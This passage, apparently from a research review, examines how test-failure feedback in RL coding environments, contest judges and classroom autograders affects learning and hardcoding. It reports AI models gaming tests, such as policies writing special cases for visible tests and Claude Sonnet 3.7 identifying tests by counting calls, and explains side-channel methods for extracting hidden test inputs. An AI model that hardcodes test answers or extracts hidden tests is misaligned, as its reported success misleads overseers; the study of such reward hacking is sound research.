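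The larger model gained about three points on both sets, and the smaller one did worse on the test set. The main results give 40.1% rather than 38.0% for the 70B model with public feedback, so its true gain on the test set may be closer to one point. Some of the printed tests also counted toward the final score, so special-casing those tests could have contributed. Because the weights were fixed, the experiment does not show what a policy would learn if these tests supplied feedback throughout training.

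### Training agents to recover from a failed patch

*FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to agents that repair bugs in real projects. When a patch fails the tests, the environment restores the original code and starts a second attempt, with a prompt that includes the failed patch and an excerpt of the test output, such as tracebacks and failed assertions. Each attempt gets its own reward, so a failed first patch earns 0 even if the second succeeds.

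The policy repaired 20.4% of its initial failures when each attempt kept its own reward, compared with 17.7% in a variant that gave both attempts a reward of 1 if the second succeeded.

The main comparison started from Qwen3.5-4B and used 4,518 training tasks. The baseline was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task. Another version allowed second attempts in training but showed the model nothing about the first attempt. The table gives results on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The last two columns show how often a second attempt succeeded after the first had failed.

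| Training | Solved on first attempt | Solved within two | Second attempt with feedback | Second attempt without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 27.9% | 36.3% | 11.6% | 13.7% |
| GRPO, single attempts | 38.9% | 48.5% | 15.7% | 18.6% |
| second attempts, no failure shown | 40.4% | 47.9% | 12.6% | – |
| second attempts, failure shown | 41.7% | 52.8% | 19.0% | 17.0% |

Feedback made second attempts less successful for the original model and the one trained with GRPO, and helped only the model that had been trained with feedback. Even for that model, showing the failed patch alone lowered the success rate from 17.0% to 15.7%, while adding the test output raised it to 19.0%. This fits the earlier evidence that seeing its own failed program can lead a model to repeat the mistake.

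The higher success rate on second attempts may not come entirely from better repair. The same tests produced the feedback, determined the reward in training and measured success in the evaluation, so a patch tailored to the printed failures would count as a success. Liufu and colleagues call this verifier-assisted recovery, and they don't report how many patches were hardcoded.

The first-attempt results don't have this problem, because the agent had read no test output, and the training projects did not overlap with the evaluation projects. But the gain over GRPO is only about three points, each method was trained only once, and the researchers chose the checkpoint partly by its performance on 100 of the 500 tasks.

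### When example tests are also reward tests

Keeping feedback tests separate from reward tests is harder when a dataset duplicates its tests. Van der Vleuten (2023) ran into this problem in the master's thesis *Dr. Boot* while training CodeT5, a 770-million-parameter model, to write and repair programs. The method, called bootstrapping, fine-tunes the model on its own programs that pass the tests. If a program fails, the model gets one chance to repair it, and if the repair also fails, training uses a reference solution instead. There is no numerical reward, but the tests still determine which of its own programs the model learns from.

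The first dataset was MBPP, where each task has three tests. When the prompt included all three, the model learned to write an `if` statement for each one. van der Vleuten then showed only the first test but still graded programs on all three, so a special case for the visible test was no longer enough to pass.

APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming problems, was harder to fix. Its problem descriptions contain example tests, and many of these are also in the hidden suite. They matched exactly in 89 of 1,951 problems, but the true overlap was larger because the two sets format their data differently. Models shown the examples overfitted to them, according to an inspection of their programs. The solution was to remove the examples from the training prompts and the expected values from the feedback, so that after a wrong answer the model was told only that its output did not match.

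The examples were also unreliable. The first reference solution passed the hidden tests on 93% of the training problems but passed the extracted example tests on only 61%. Feedback from those examples would often have prompted the model to repair a correct program.

It's hard to tell how much withholding the values hurt performance, because every version of the model solved fewer than 1% of the APPS test problems when allowed one program and one repair. The model was small, and most problem descriptions were longer than the text it had been trained to read.

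Van der Vleuten compared two feedback levels in training on MBPP. One set of models received only a notice that the code was wrong, and the other received the error or the actual and expected values. The table shows the percentage of 500 test tasks solved before and after one repair, averaged over three training runs.

| Feedback in training | Evaluated with the notice | Evaluated with details |
|---|---|---|
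| notice only | 17.5 → 20.3 | 18.5 → 21.4 |
| details | 17.1 → 18.7 | 18.4 → 19.9 |

Models repaired slightly more programs after training with only the notice than after training with the detailed message, even when the evaluation included details, but the standard deviation across the three runs was up to 2.4 points. The comparison also can't show the effect of revealing an expected value, because the prompt contained the first test in both conditions and the detailed message added only the actual value or the error.

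### Using the message in the weight update

In all of these methods, the failure message changes the model's next attempt, and the result of that attempt determines the update. The self-distillation method from Hübotter and colleagues instead trains the model toward the predictions it makes when it rereads its program alongside the failure message.

Let $x$ be the task, $f$ the feedback, and $y_{<t}$ the part of the program before token $t$. The model without feedback, called the student, assigns probabilities $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})$ to the possible next tokens. The same model with the feedback in view, called the teacher, assigns probabilities $q(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})$. The loss is

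$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The update treats the teacher as fixed, so the student has to move toward the teacher and not the other way around.

GRPO assigns the same number to every token in a program. The self-distillation loss can instead make `return xs[len(xs) // 2]` less likely without changing the probability of `xs = sorted(xs)`. In an experiment with Qwen3-8B on 131 LiveCodeBench problems, accuracy rose from 27.9% to 41.2% with GRPO and to 48.8% with self-distillation. A version that averaged the teacher's judgments into one number per program also beat GRPO, so some of the gain came from the feedback and not only from scoring tokens separately.

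The teacher may also read a successful program if another of the student's attempts at the same task passed. Hübotter and colleagues tested the contributions separately, in shorter training runs.

| What the teacher read | Student's accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| failure message | 39.9% |
| the student's own successful program | 42.6% |
| both kinds of feedback | 48.3% |
| both, plus the failed program | 44.5% |

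Failure messages alone did worse than successful programs alone, but the two together did much better than either. The prompt template includes the message only when no attempt at the task succeeded, so it helps most where every attempt has scored zero and a binary reward gives no training signal. Adding the failed program made the teacher favor the approach that had just failed, which reduced the variety of the student's programs.

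These accuracies don't measure performance on new problems. The tests used in training were a random half of the validation tests, and the student appears to have trained and validated on the same 131 problems. Code that special-cases the training tests would usually fail the other half, so simple hardcoding can't explain the result. But the student could have learned the solutions to these problems. The same is true of GRPO, so the comparison is still informative, although self-distillation may be better at memorizing solutions.

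The method also depends on a capable teacher. Its advantage over GRPO grew with model size in the Qwen3 family, and on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model it did worse than GRPO.

Barnes (2026), in *Surprisal-Guided Selection*, tested a different kind of task and found no benefit from feedback. A 120-billion-parameter model wrote GPU programs for five KernelBench tasks, which reward speed as well as correctness. After brief self-distillation, 26.3% of its programs were correct and faster than the reference when the teacher read execution feedback, compared with 30.4% when it did not. The model trained with feedback scored 3 to 5 points lower in all three runs, though scores varied much more than that between runs.

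Barnes suggests that a continuous speed score already provides most of the information the feedback could add. The model had also learned to write correct programs before the experiment began, so there were few errors to explain, and a measured running time doesn't show how to make a program faster. Both versions scored below the 39.8% that Barnes reports for the same tasks without adaptation, so the result is weak evidence about feedback in a successful training run.

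### When the student memorizes what only the teacher saw

When an answer is wrong, the teacher reads feedback that includes the test's input and expected value. The student never reads this feedback, but the weight update could still teach it the expected value. Researchers call this privileged information because it is available during training but not when the model is used.

Hübotter and colleagues also trained the model on single problems that it almost never solved, and the results show that it can learn a lot from failure messages. On nine very hard problems, self-distillation found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for independent attempts and 35.6% for a conversation with feedback. Every reward was zero until the first success, so anything the model had learned by then came from the failure messages.

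Whether the student learns a rule or a value depends on how the loss treats unlikely tokens. Let $p_k$ and $q_k$ be the student's and teacher's probabilities for token $k$. Differentiating the loss shows that an update changes the student's score for that token in proportion to

$$p_k\left(\log\frac{q_k}{p_k} + \mathrm{KL}\right).$$

Suppose the student has written `xs = sorted(xs)` in its median function, and the teacher has read that `[1, 2, 3, 10]` should give 2.5. In the table, each possible next line counts as a single token, and the probabilities are invented.

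| Next line | Student | Teacher | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return xs[len(xs) // 2]` | 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.26 |
| `n = len(xs)`, which begins the honest repair | 0.0999 | 0.60 | +0.26 |
| `if xs == [1, 2, 3, 10]:` | 0.0001 | 0.10 | +0.0008 |

The teacher rates the special case a thousand times as likely as the student does, but the special case's score rises over 300 times more slowly than the honest repair's because the loss weights each line by the student's own probability. The teacher also evaluates only programs the student wrote, so it can't teach the student to return 2.5 inside the special case until the student starts writing that `if` statement. In the coding experiments, the loss compared only the student's 20 most likely tokens individually and grouped the rest together, which made rare values even harder to learn.

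These protections weaken if the student already has a habit of writing special cases. They disappear if the student is trained to copy complete programs that the teacher wrote while seeing the feedback, because one example can then contain both the input and the expected value. Hübotter and colleagues tried this kind of copying as a baseline, using only the teacher's successful programs, and it reached 42.7%.

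ContextRL, which Liufu and colleagues describe in their review of related work, has the same risk. It shows a model a report on its mistakes, written with access to the reference solution, and the model answers again. Training then deletes the report and reinforces the new answer as if the model had produced it from the task alone. If the report mentioned an expected value and the model copied it, the update would teach the model to produce that value without having seen it.

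Memorization is therefore most likely when training copies whole programs, the same tasks come up repeatedly, and the teacher has the expected value but not the rule behind it. A hard contest problem can easily meet the last condition. The median task rarely would, because most teachers can work out the averaging rule from the expected value of 2.5.

### Feedback from tests that another model wrote

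A policy can also train on detailed feedback without reading any of the official tests. In *EXECCRITIC*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained one agent to write tests and another to repair code. The test agent reads the bug report and the original project, then writes a test that must fail on the unrepaired code. The environment locks this test so the repair agent can't change it to suit its patch. The repair agent can read the test's output and revise its patch up to five times.

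Official tests and reference patches still help set the rewards. The test agent gets nothing for a valid test unless it fails on the original code and passes on the reference patch. Beyond that, its reward depends on how well the test separates correct patches from incorrect ones, measured by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{share of correct patches that pass} + \text{share of incorrect patches that fail}\big).$$

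Suppose all four correct patches in a sample pass the test `median([1, 2, 3, 10]) == 2.5`, but so does one of the four incorrect patches, because it averages the two middle values only in lists of four. The measure is 0.875, which earns a reward of 0.5. A test that also caught that patch would earn 1. The reward therefore encourages the test agent to write tests that expose special cases, as long as the sample contains some.

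Before training, the quality of the tests determined whether feedback helped. The repair agent, based on a Qwen 3.5 model, solved 61.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with no supplied tests. It solved 57.3% with tests from an untrained copy of the same model and 65.3% with tests from GPT-5.6 Sol. A wrong test can make the agent discard a correct patch, and a weak one can end the attempt too early, because the environment submits the first patch that passes.

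After training, 62.2% of the test agent's tests failed on the original code and passed on the reference patch, up from 22.2%. The trained repair agent solved 68.3% of tasks without tests and 72.6% when paired with the trained test agent. Tao and colleagues did not match the compute budgets, so some of the 4.3-point difference may come from the extra computation used to write tests and revise patches.

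This arrangement keeps the official expected values out of the feedback, but they can still leak slowly through the reward. The repair agent's reward also depends partly on passing the generated test, which the agent can read, so it has some reason to fit its code to that test.

### Does more detail in training cause more hardcoding?

None of these training experiments both varies the feedback level and counts hardcoded programs. Gehring et al. and Liufu et al. each removed feedback from training but measured only how many tasks the models solved. Van der Vleuten came closest. The model wrote the `if` statements when it could read all three tests, but van der Vleuten didn't count them, and varied the number of tests in the prompt rather than the detail in the failure message.

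A direct test would train copies of one policy on the same tasks with the same reward tests and vary only the failure message. Some of the tests shown in the message would have to count toward the reward, because otherwise hardcoding their answers would earn nothing. If the earlier analysis is right, hardcoding should increase sharply at the first level of detail that includes an input with its expected value.

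Researchers could then test the trained policies on new tasks with detailed messages, to see whether the policies had developed a habit of copying values, and on old tasks with no messages, to see which values they had memorized.

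## What programming contest judges tell contestants

Organizers of programming contests face much the same choice as the designer of a coding environment. Contestants submit programs, software called a judge scores them on hidden tests, and the organizers decide how much the judge reports about a failure. *Structure, Scoring and Purpose of Computing Competitions* (Cormack, Munro and colleagues, 2006) describes a tradeoff in which a contestant who sees the failed test can learn from it but can't then fairly resubmit for credit on the same test. The largest contests allow resubmission and keep the tests hidden.

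### A single verdict and a time penalty

In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three students share one computer for five hours. ICPC's *Judging Notes* (2025) list five responses to a submission: accepted, wrong answer, time limit exceeded, runtime error and compiler error. For a rejected program, the judge reports only the first error found and gives no partial credit.

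The contest ranks teams by the number of problems they solve and breaks ties by penalty minutes. Each solved problem adds the time from the start of the contest to the accepted submission, plus 20 minutes for every earlier rejection on that problem. A team that solves a problem an hour into the contest, after two rejections, gets 100 penalty minutes. Compiler errors and failed attempts at problems the team never solves add no penalty.

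Erdősné Németh and Zsakó (2018) point out in *Grading Systems for Algorithmic Contests* that the penalty gives teams a reason to test their programs before submitting them. They consider this style of grading acceptable only for older, well-practiced contestants, who can work out what went wrong from very little information.

In some ICPC problems, called interactive problems, a judge program exchanges messages with the contestant's program while it runs. To expose errors, the judge program may choose each input in response to earlier output, in which case the contestant has no fixed input to copy.

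### From no results to full scores at the IOI

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary-school students, used to tell contestants much less about their submissions than it does now. At the 2005 IOI, the judge ran each submission on the sample test from the problem statement and graded it on the hidden tests only after the day's contest ended. Contestants could run their programs on the judging machine with their own inputs, but they could lose many points for a small mistake that those inputs didn't reveal.

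The organizers of the 2009 IOI added an easy task with full feedback to each day of the contest, according to the *General Assembly Minutes of the Meetings held in Plovdiv, Bulgaria* (2009). IOI's *Task Overview Sheet* (2009) for the first day lists full feedback for one task, partial feedback for two and none for the fourth. In a panel discussion that week, speakers said that grading during the contest would reduce the harm from small errors, but that mistakes in the organizers' own tests could waste contestants' time.

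The next year, the IOI introduced tokens. Under its *Competition rules* for 2010, contestants had at least five tokens per task and could use one to see a submission's score on the official tests and which subtasks it had solved. (A subtask is a part of the task with its own tests and points.) For an unsolved subtask, they also saw the name of a failed test and the reason it failed, such as a wrong output or a crash.

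The IOI dropped tokens in 2013 and began reporting the score of every submission. The *International Committee Minutes of the Meetings held in Brisbane, Australia* (2013) give simpler rules as the reason. Ben Burton, who chaired the host country's scientific committee, said tokens had already amounted to full feedback. The committee expected contestants to spend less time testing their code, but also to catch minor mistakes, so that scores would better reflect their effort. It wanted to limit submissions to prevent automated ones.

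IOI's *General Assembly Minutes of the Meetings held in Brisbane, Australia* (2013) records a limit of 100 submissions per task, at least a minute apart. The judge also shuffled the order of the tests between submissions, which made individual tests harder to track. On the first day the grading system broke down, and contestants went without timely feedback for much of the contest. One contestant, whose program used too much memory because of a trivial error, appealed, arguing that feedback would have revealed the error. The organizers rejected the appeal, saying that the contestant could have noticed such a large excess without help.

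The rules for IOI 2025 and IOI 2026 allow 50 submissions per task. The judge reports a score for each subtask. If a subtask isn't fully solved, the judge also gives the number of the first test among those with the lowest score, and a reason such as "Execution timed out". Contestants don't see the test data, their program's output or other execution details during the contest. The order of the tests is now fixed, as it was at IOI 2018, so a contestant can see, for example, that an edit moved the first failure from test 4 to test 9. Wrong submissions carry no penalty, because the final score is the sum of the best results on each subtask.

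### Judges that vary the detail

Some judges let problem authors choose a different feedback level for each group of tests. *What participants see while solving*, from the online judge Eolymp, describes three settings: the result of every test, the first failure without its number, and the first failure with its number. An author can show every result for the example tests, so that participants can check whether they understood the format, and show little for the graded tests. Eolymp never shows participants what their program wrote to standard error, so a program can't reveal hidden test input by printing it there.

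A judge can also describe the kind of mistake without showing the test. In some tasks at the European Junior Olympiad in Informatics (EJOI), the contestant's program calls functions supplied by the judge. EJOI's *Contest Environment* specifies messages such as "Invalid argument" or "Too many calls" for programs that misuse these functions. Erdősné Németh and Zsakó recommend similar messages for practice. If the task is to find the shortest path through a network, for example, the judge could report that the path includes an invalid point, or that it is valid but not the shortest.

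Practice sites vary widely in how much they show users. The Australian training site ORAC shows a program's output only on sample tests. On oj.uz, the results page for baneling100's *Submission #7523* (2014) lists each test's verdict, running time, memory use and grader message. LeetCode prints the failing input with the actual and expected outputs, which suits users who are there to learn.

Cormack and colleagues proposed two ways for a contest to offer more detail. A contestant could give up the right to resubmit in order to see a test's input and output, although they worried that this would reward strategy over programming. Alternatively, the judge could run the program on tests that resemble the real ones but don't affect the score.

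Judges can also add tests after contestants submit their programs. Erdősné Németh and Zsakó describe contests on Codeforces in which anyone has 24 hours to find inputs that break the submitted programs. The judge then adds those inputs to the official tests and reruns every program, so one that fits only the original tests can still fail.

### How verdicts can reveal a hidden test

A contestant can learn about a hidden input by submitting a program whose result depends on some property of it. The Incredible Holk's *fun with side channels* (2018) gives the example of a function that should square a number, with one hidden test. The program returns the right answer if the input is 0 and a wrong one otherwise, so a failure shows that the input isn't 0. Testing whether the input is below some value is faster, because each result can halve the remaining range. For a whole number between 0 and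 10 million, 24 submissions are enough.

This method works only if the contestant knows how to produce a right answer. Otherwise every submission fails, and a bare `fail` reveals nothing about the input. But if the judge distinguishes between kinds of failure, the contestant can still learn about the input by having the program crash in one case and return a wrong value in the other. In *Security of Programming Contest Systems*, Forišek lists how a program ended, its running time and its memory use as the most common sources of such information.

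Suppose a hard problem has one hidden test, the list `[1, 2, 3, 10]`, and contestants know only that it contains four whole numbers from 1 to 16. Each number has 16 possible values, or four bits, so the list has 16 bits. To find the last number, a contestant submits a program that crashes if the number is above 8 and otherwise returns a wrong answer. The program crashes. The next three programs test whether the number is above 12 (no), above 10 (no) and above 9 (yes), which leaves only 10. The same procedure finds the other three numbers, so the whole list takes 16 submissions.

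More detailed reports reduce that total:

| What the judge distinguishes | Possible reports | Bits per submission | Submissions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| only `fail` | 1 | 0 | impossible |
| wrong answer or crash | 2 | 1 | 16 |
| wrong answer, crash or timeout | 3 | 1.58 | 11 |
| the same three, or too much memory | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 16 different running times | 16 | 4 | 4 |

The third row corresponds to the ICPC, where 11 rejections would add 220 penalty minutes if the team went on to solve the problem. The fourth row is close to the IOI's list of reasons. An IOI contestant would use eight of the 50 allowed submissions and lose no points.

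Real tests are usually much larger. A list of 1,000 numbers, each up to a million, contains about 20,000 bits, while 50 submissions at two bits each reveal only 100 bits per subtask. Reporting one failed test per subtask also limits what contestants can learn. A program written only to extract information about the tests fails all of them, so the report always describes the first. To learn about the second test, a contestant has to submit a program that passes the first.

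However, a contestant doesn't need the whole input. The length of a list and one of its elements may be enough to recognize a test, and the program then needs only the right answer for it. The answer is easiest to find when it is yes or no, and Forišek warns that these attacks tend to succeed on yes-or-no tasks. The IOI's 2005 rules dealt with a simpler trick, a program that always prints "NO", by putting tests with that answer in groups with other tests and awarding points only if the program passed the whole group. Forišek concludes that in some types of contest, organizers can't prevent contestants from recovering test data and can only limit how much they recover, by using good tests and choosing carefully what the judge reports.

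### When using the test data counts as cheating

The IOI's rules, in wording that dates from 2020 or earlier, forbid contestants from reverse-engineering the test data to write solutions that depend heavily on it. They don't forbid learning about the tests otherwise. Reverse-engineering counts as cheating only if the solution would pass significantly fewer tests on an equivalent set, such as one generated with a different random seed. EJOI's *Contest Rules* include the same criterion.

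Łącki (2022), in *ISC procedures and policies*, explains how the IOI's scientific committee interprets the rule. Contestants may extract information to debug a program that they intend to be correct in general. The document lists these as allowed:

- adding assertions to find a bug
- tuning a parameter that affects speed
- choosing between approximate methods according to the structure of the input, if the contestant defined the cases without information from the tests
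- ignoring a large class of valid inputs in the hope that no test contains one, if the contestant chose the class independently of the tests

The committee treats code that tries to isolate a single test as cheating or highly suspicious. Its example is a condition that checks whether an array has exactly 31,337 elements and a 42 at position 2.

Debugging with assertions can help the organizers too. At the 2013 IOI, a contestant's assertions revealed an error in one of the official test files 20 minutes before the end of the second day. The organizers estimated that four contestants had each lost 30 to 70 minutes looking for a bug that didn't exist. The 2026 rules of the Baltic Olympiad in Informatics (BOI) forbid any attempt to access the hidden test data, a rule that could be read as banning this kind of debugging.

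The IOI's criterion would catch a median function with a special case for `[1, 2, 3, 10]`. But it detects only dependence on particular tests, so a function that averages the middle elements only in lists of two or four numbers would keep its score if the test generator never produced longer even-length lists. The IOI accepts this limitation. Łącki writes that if an incorrect solution earns points because the tests are weak, that isn't sufficient reason to change the tests or rejudge.

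Tuning is harder to classify. The committee allows it because the contestant intends the program to work on all inputs. But a contestant who tries 20 settings and keeps the one that passes may have found one that suits only those tests, so the program could do worse on new ones. Organizers can check for this by running the program on new tests, even though they can't observe the contestant's intention.

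The new tests do have to be equivalent, which rules out harder held-out tests like those in *SpecBench*.

### From contestants to a trained model

Submission limits work differently in training. An IOI contestant has 50 submissions per task and remembers the result of each one. In *RLEF*, the policy could write about 720 programs per problem over all of training, but it could read only the messages from its current conversation, which held at most three programs. If each message carried two bits, the policy would have at most four bits of information about the hidden tests before writing its third program. An agent that can run the tests freely can learn much more about them. In *Building to the Test*, Claude ran the tests 114 times in one run, more than twice the IOI's limit.

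The threat of disqualification has no direct equivalent in training either. A prohibition in the prompt may not be enough, as the agents that read planted test files showed. To give a rule consequences, the designer has to detect violations and lower the reward for them.

The ICPC's time penalty is easier to copy, for example by subtracting a little from the final reward for each failed submission. This might teach a policy that can run code to test its programs before submitting them, but it would do less to discourage hardcoding. Solving a problem improves a team's ranking no matter how many penalty minutes it adds. Similarly, a hardcoded program that passes would earn more reward than an honest attempt that fails, unless the penalty were very large.

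Training also has a different purpose from a contest, which measures how well people can already program and so can give them little help. Training is supposed to improve the policy, so a practice site is the closer analogy. But a practice site's users gain almost nothing by hardcoding an answer, while a policy can get full reward that way if the tests it sees in detail also determine the reward. Copying a practice site's detailed messages would therefore be risky without also changing which tests count toward the reward.

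The fresh-set criterion transfers most directly to training environments. Contest organizers apply it when they suspect cheating, but an environment that can generate tests could apply it to every program. Suppose a policy's program passes all ten tests in the median suite because it has special cases for the three even-length lists. On ten new tests with the same mix of list lengths, that program would pass about seven, while a program that handles even-length lists correctly would still pass all ten.

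## What classroom autograders tell students

A classroom autograder runs tests on students' programs and returns a mark, usually within minutes. Students can often resubmit until the deadline, so the teacher has to decide how much each report reveals. Teachers want students to learn from the reports, while contest organizers mainly want to rank people.

*Autograder Lab*, an exercise from a course called CS 501, puts readers in the role of a teaching assistant deciding how much an autograder should tell students about failed tests. The autograder first prints only the names of failed tests, and a student complains that this isn't enough to find the bug. The assistant adds each test's input, expected output and actual output. Some students then start using the autograder as a debugger, and one hardcodes the test cases and gets a perfect score. The assistant removes the inputs and prints only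 the test names and the expected and actual outputs of the first failed test. Readers have to defeat this version by getting full marks for a function whose purpose they don't know. The assistant finally goes back to names alone, and students flood the course forum with questions about what `test_1` and `test_8` check.

The story is fictional, but teachers have measured what happens at several of its steps.

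### Why hiding the input is not enough

The exercise leaves readers to find the attack themselves. The general weakness is that a program receives each hidden input when the test runs, and the failure message prints whatever the program returns, so a student can write a program that returns a description of its input instead of an answer. If the hidden test is `median([1, 2, 3, 10])`, a program that writes each number as two digits and joins them would produce the message `expected 2.5, got 1020310`, which contains both the input and the expected value. If the autograder prints one failing test per submission, a student can read ten tests in ten submissions and pass them all with the eleventh.

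Removing the actual output closes this route, but, as in programming contests, a program can still use an expected value if it recognizes the test, for example by the length of a list. If the tests always run in the same order in one process, the program can identify each test by counting its calls, as Claude Sonnet 3.7's code did on one *ImpossibleBench* task. A designer who wants to prevent copying therefore has to hide the expected value as well as the input.

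### Test names, values and explanations

*Investigating the Essential of Meaningful Automated Formative Feedback for Programming Assignments* (Hao, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) compared three kinds of report in a second programming course. Each of the 46 students attended one of three lab sessions, and each session got a different kind of report on the same three Java assignments. The first group saw what each test checked and whether it passed. The second also saw an example input with the expected and actual outputs. The third saw all of this plus hints that the researchers had written for the five most common mistakes on each test. The table shows average marks out of 100.

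| Report | Students | Assignment 1 | Assignment 2 | Assignment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| what each test checks, pass or fail | 16 | 70.0 | 64.5 | 79.5 |
| the same, plus values | 15 | 95.4 | 86.3 | 83.8 |
| the same, plus values and hints | 15 | 95.0 | 94.2 | 91.7 |

The first group did significantly worse than the other two. The hints made no significant difference. Students who got them did average about eight points more on the last two assignments, and groups of 15 are too small to rule out a real benefit of that size. The advantage of values over names alone shrank from 25 points on the first assignment to 4 on the third.

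Everyone in a lab session got the same report, so differences between the sessions, such as how much classmates helped each other, could explain part of the result. Hao and colleagues also don't say whether students were graded on the same tests they saw. If so, some of the gain could have come from writing programs to match the printed values.

Students who saw no values submitted more often than the others, especially in the last three days before a deadline. Hao and colleagues argue that these students were probably just checking guesses, since they scored lower despite submitting more. Teachers often interpret such frequent submission as gaming the system. In a later experiment with 76 students, described in *Towards understanding the effective design of automated formative feedback for programming assignments* (2022), Hao, Smith and colleagues again concluded that comparing expected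 and actual outputs was critical to learning.

In *A Case For Reflection In Autograding*, Hogg (2024) found the opposite relationship between detail and the number of submissions. Students implemented a linked list, a chain of nodes in which each node points to the next. For 47 students, the autograder described the steps of each test and printed the expected and actual contents of the list. For another 45, it set up the list's internal state directly, called a single method and explained in words what had gone wrong. One message described the failing situation without printing the test's values, saying that the method should not have emptied a particular field "when called on a sequence with two elements, neither of which was current".

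| | Expected and actual contents | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| first submission, average mark | 31.0 | 47.6 |
| final submission, average mark | 81.1 | 96.4 |
| submissions per student | 6.6 | 14.8 |

Hogg thinks many students who got the ordinary messages gave up, while the others kept going because each message helped. Students can therefore submit many times either because the feedback is too vague or because it is useful, so the number of submissions is a poor measure of gaming.

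The first submissions differed by 17 points before anyone had read a message. With the old tests, a fault in one method could also make other methods' tests fail, while the new tests checked each method separately. By their last submission, students who got written explanations had recovered 93% of the marks they missed on their first, compared with 73% for the others. The more precise tests may explain some of that difference, but Hogg graded the final programs by hand and concluded that the better explanations mattered most.

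Teachers can also add detail by marking smaller parts of an assignment separately. Falkner, Vivian and colleagues (2014), in *Increasing the effectiveness of automated assessment by increasing marking granularity and feedback units*, collected four years of data and analyzed one course in depth. Students got better results before the deadline on assignments with more units of feedback. Part of the difference may be arithmetic, because a half-working program can get no marks when graded as a whole but half the marks when graded in ten parts. A pass-rate reward differs from a binary reward in the same way.

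### Tokens that buy information about hidden tests

Marmoset, which the University of Maryland began using in 2004, limits how often students can get feedback on hidden tests. Spacco, Padua-Perez and colleagues, in *Experiences with Marmoset*, describe four kinds of test:

- student tests, which students write themselves
- public tests, which students can read and run
- release tests, which are hidden, but students can buy limited information about them
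- secret tests, whose results students don't see until after the deadline

Once a program passes all the public tests, the student can use a token on the release tests. Marmoset then shows how many failed and names the first two. In a poker project, for example, a student might learn that four tests failed and that the first two were `testFullHouse` and `testFourOfAKind`. Each student normally has three tokens, and each token comes back 24 hours after use. A course at the University of Waterloo uses the same system but returns one token every 12 hours.

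The tokens are meant to make students start early and think before they ask for feedback. In a survey of 70 students, 49 agreed that release testing had encouraged them to start earlier, and 53 preferred it to testing only after the deadline. 24 said it made them more confident, while 26 said the opposite. Spacco and colleagues suspect that some students saw a test fail but couldn't work out why.

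No controlled comparison supports these answers, because the university had changed its introductory courses at the same time. A similar scheme was less successful at changing when students worked. *A Comparison of Immediate and Scheduled Feedback in Introductory Programming Projects* (Leinonen, Denny and Whalley, 2022) cites an experiment by Irwin and Edwards in which each submission used up part of an "energy bar" that slowly refilled. Students made fewer submissions but didn't start earlier.

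One Maryland instructor reported that, with release tests, task descriptions no longer had to contain every detail, since students could check their interpretation against the tests. This would be risky in a training environment, because the policy could learn the unstated requirements only from hidden test results.

A 24-hour wait has no effect on a policy, so the equivalent of a token would be a fixed number of hidden-test reports per attempt. The rule that a program must first pass the public tests is easier to transfer. It keeps the policy from using up reports on mistakes that a public test would have caught.

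### Penalties for making a program worse

In *Stop the (Autograder) Insanity* (2021), Baniassad, Zamprogno and colleagues penalized students only when a submission lowered their grade. The students worked in pairs on a project for a software engineering course at the University of British Columbia, and 42 tests graded their programs. When a pair's grade fell, the pair permanently lost half the difference from its final grade, so a fall from 89 to 87 took off one point. The teachers forgave each pair's worst drop. The table compares this term with the previous one, which had no penalty.

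| | No penalty (163 pairs) | Penalty (137 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| submissions per pair | 9.0 | 4.6 |
| submissions that lowered the grade | 8.5% | 2.0% |
| pairs that lowered their grade at least once | 46% | 6.5% |
| median grade | 97% | 96% |
| average grade | 92% | 82% |

Submissions fell by 48%, but students' reliance on the autograder probably fell by less. In the first term, the researchers counted uploads as submissions, because they couldn't separate requests for a grade from uploads that only shared unfinished work with a partner. Uploading a broken version didn't lower a student's grade that term, since only the best version counted. The penalty gave students a reason to keep unfinished work elsewhere, even if they wanted just as much feedback.

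The teachers also removed a 12-hour wait between grade requests, which should have increased submissions, and added basic checks of whether a program would run on the grading machine, which could have reduced them. They stopped giving marks for test coverage, the share of the code that students' own tests run, so the researchers left out first-term uploads that had improved only coverage.

The average grade fell by ten points while the median fell by only one, so a minority of pairs must have done much worse. The penalties averaged only 1.5 points. One pair said it failed because it hesitated to submit and missed the deadline. Twelve others said they had stopped at 90–95% rather than risk a penalty, although their first drop would have carried no penalty. Baniassad and colleagues suspect that the earlier grades were inflated and that the lower ones measured students' understanding better,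 but they call this conjecture.

Of the 241 students who answered a survey, 83 said they had tested their own code more and 50 mentioned stress. The researchers couldn't check the quality of those tests, because many students didn't upload them.

This penalty would sometimes discourage a policy from making useful edits. For example, it would penalize averaging the two middle values in every list, because that nearly correct version of the median function fails more tests than the original. Hardcoding a special case for `[1, 2, 3, 10]` would bring no penalty, because it breaks no test that passed before.

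### Random tests and hidden answers

Fuzz testing means running a program on many random inputs. *Fuzz Testing Projects in Massive Courses* (Sridhara, Hou and colleagues, 2016) describes a fuzz test added to the first project in CS 61A, a large introductory course at the University of California, Berkeley. For the hardest question, students wrote the main loop of a dice game. The autograder first ran nine tests that the teachers had written to target particular mistakes, and printed the expected and actual values for any failure. If all nine passed, it ran 100 random games.

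Of the 1,355 students who attempted the question, 656 (48.4%) at some point wrote a program that passed all nine targeted tests but failed on random inputs. The most common errors were ordinary mistakes, such as not switching players after a turn or stopping the game after two turns. This supports the earlier point that a held-out gap doesn't prove hardcoding.

The tests ran on students' own computers, so a file of expected outputs would have let students copy the answers. The teachers combined the correct outputs of all 100 games into one hash, which doesn't reveal the original values. The autograder compared this hash with the hash of the student's outputs and reported only whether they matched, so students couldn't tell which game had gone wrong.

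This protection was expensive for students and teachers:

- The median time to fix an error was 3.4 hours for the fuzz test and 18 minutes for the targeted tests.
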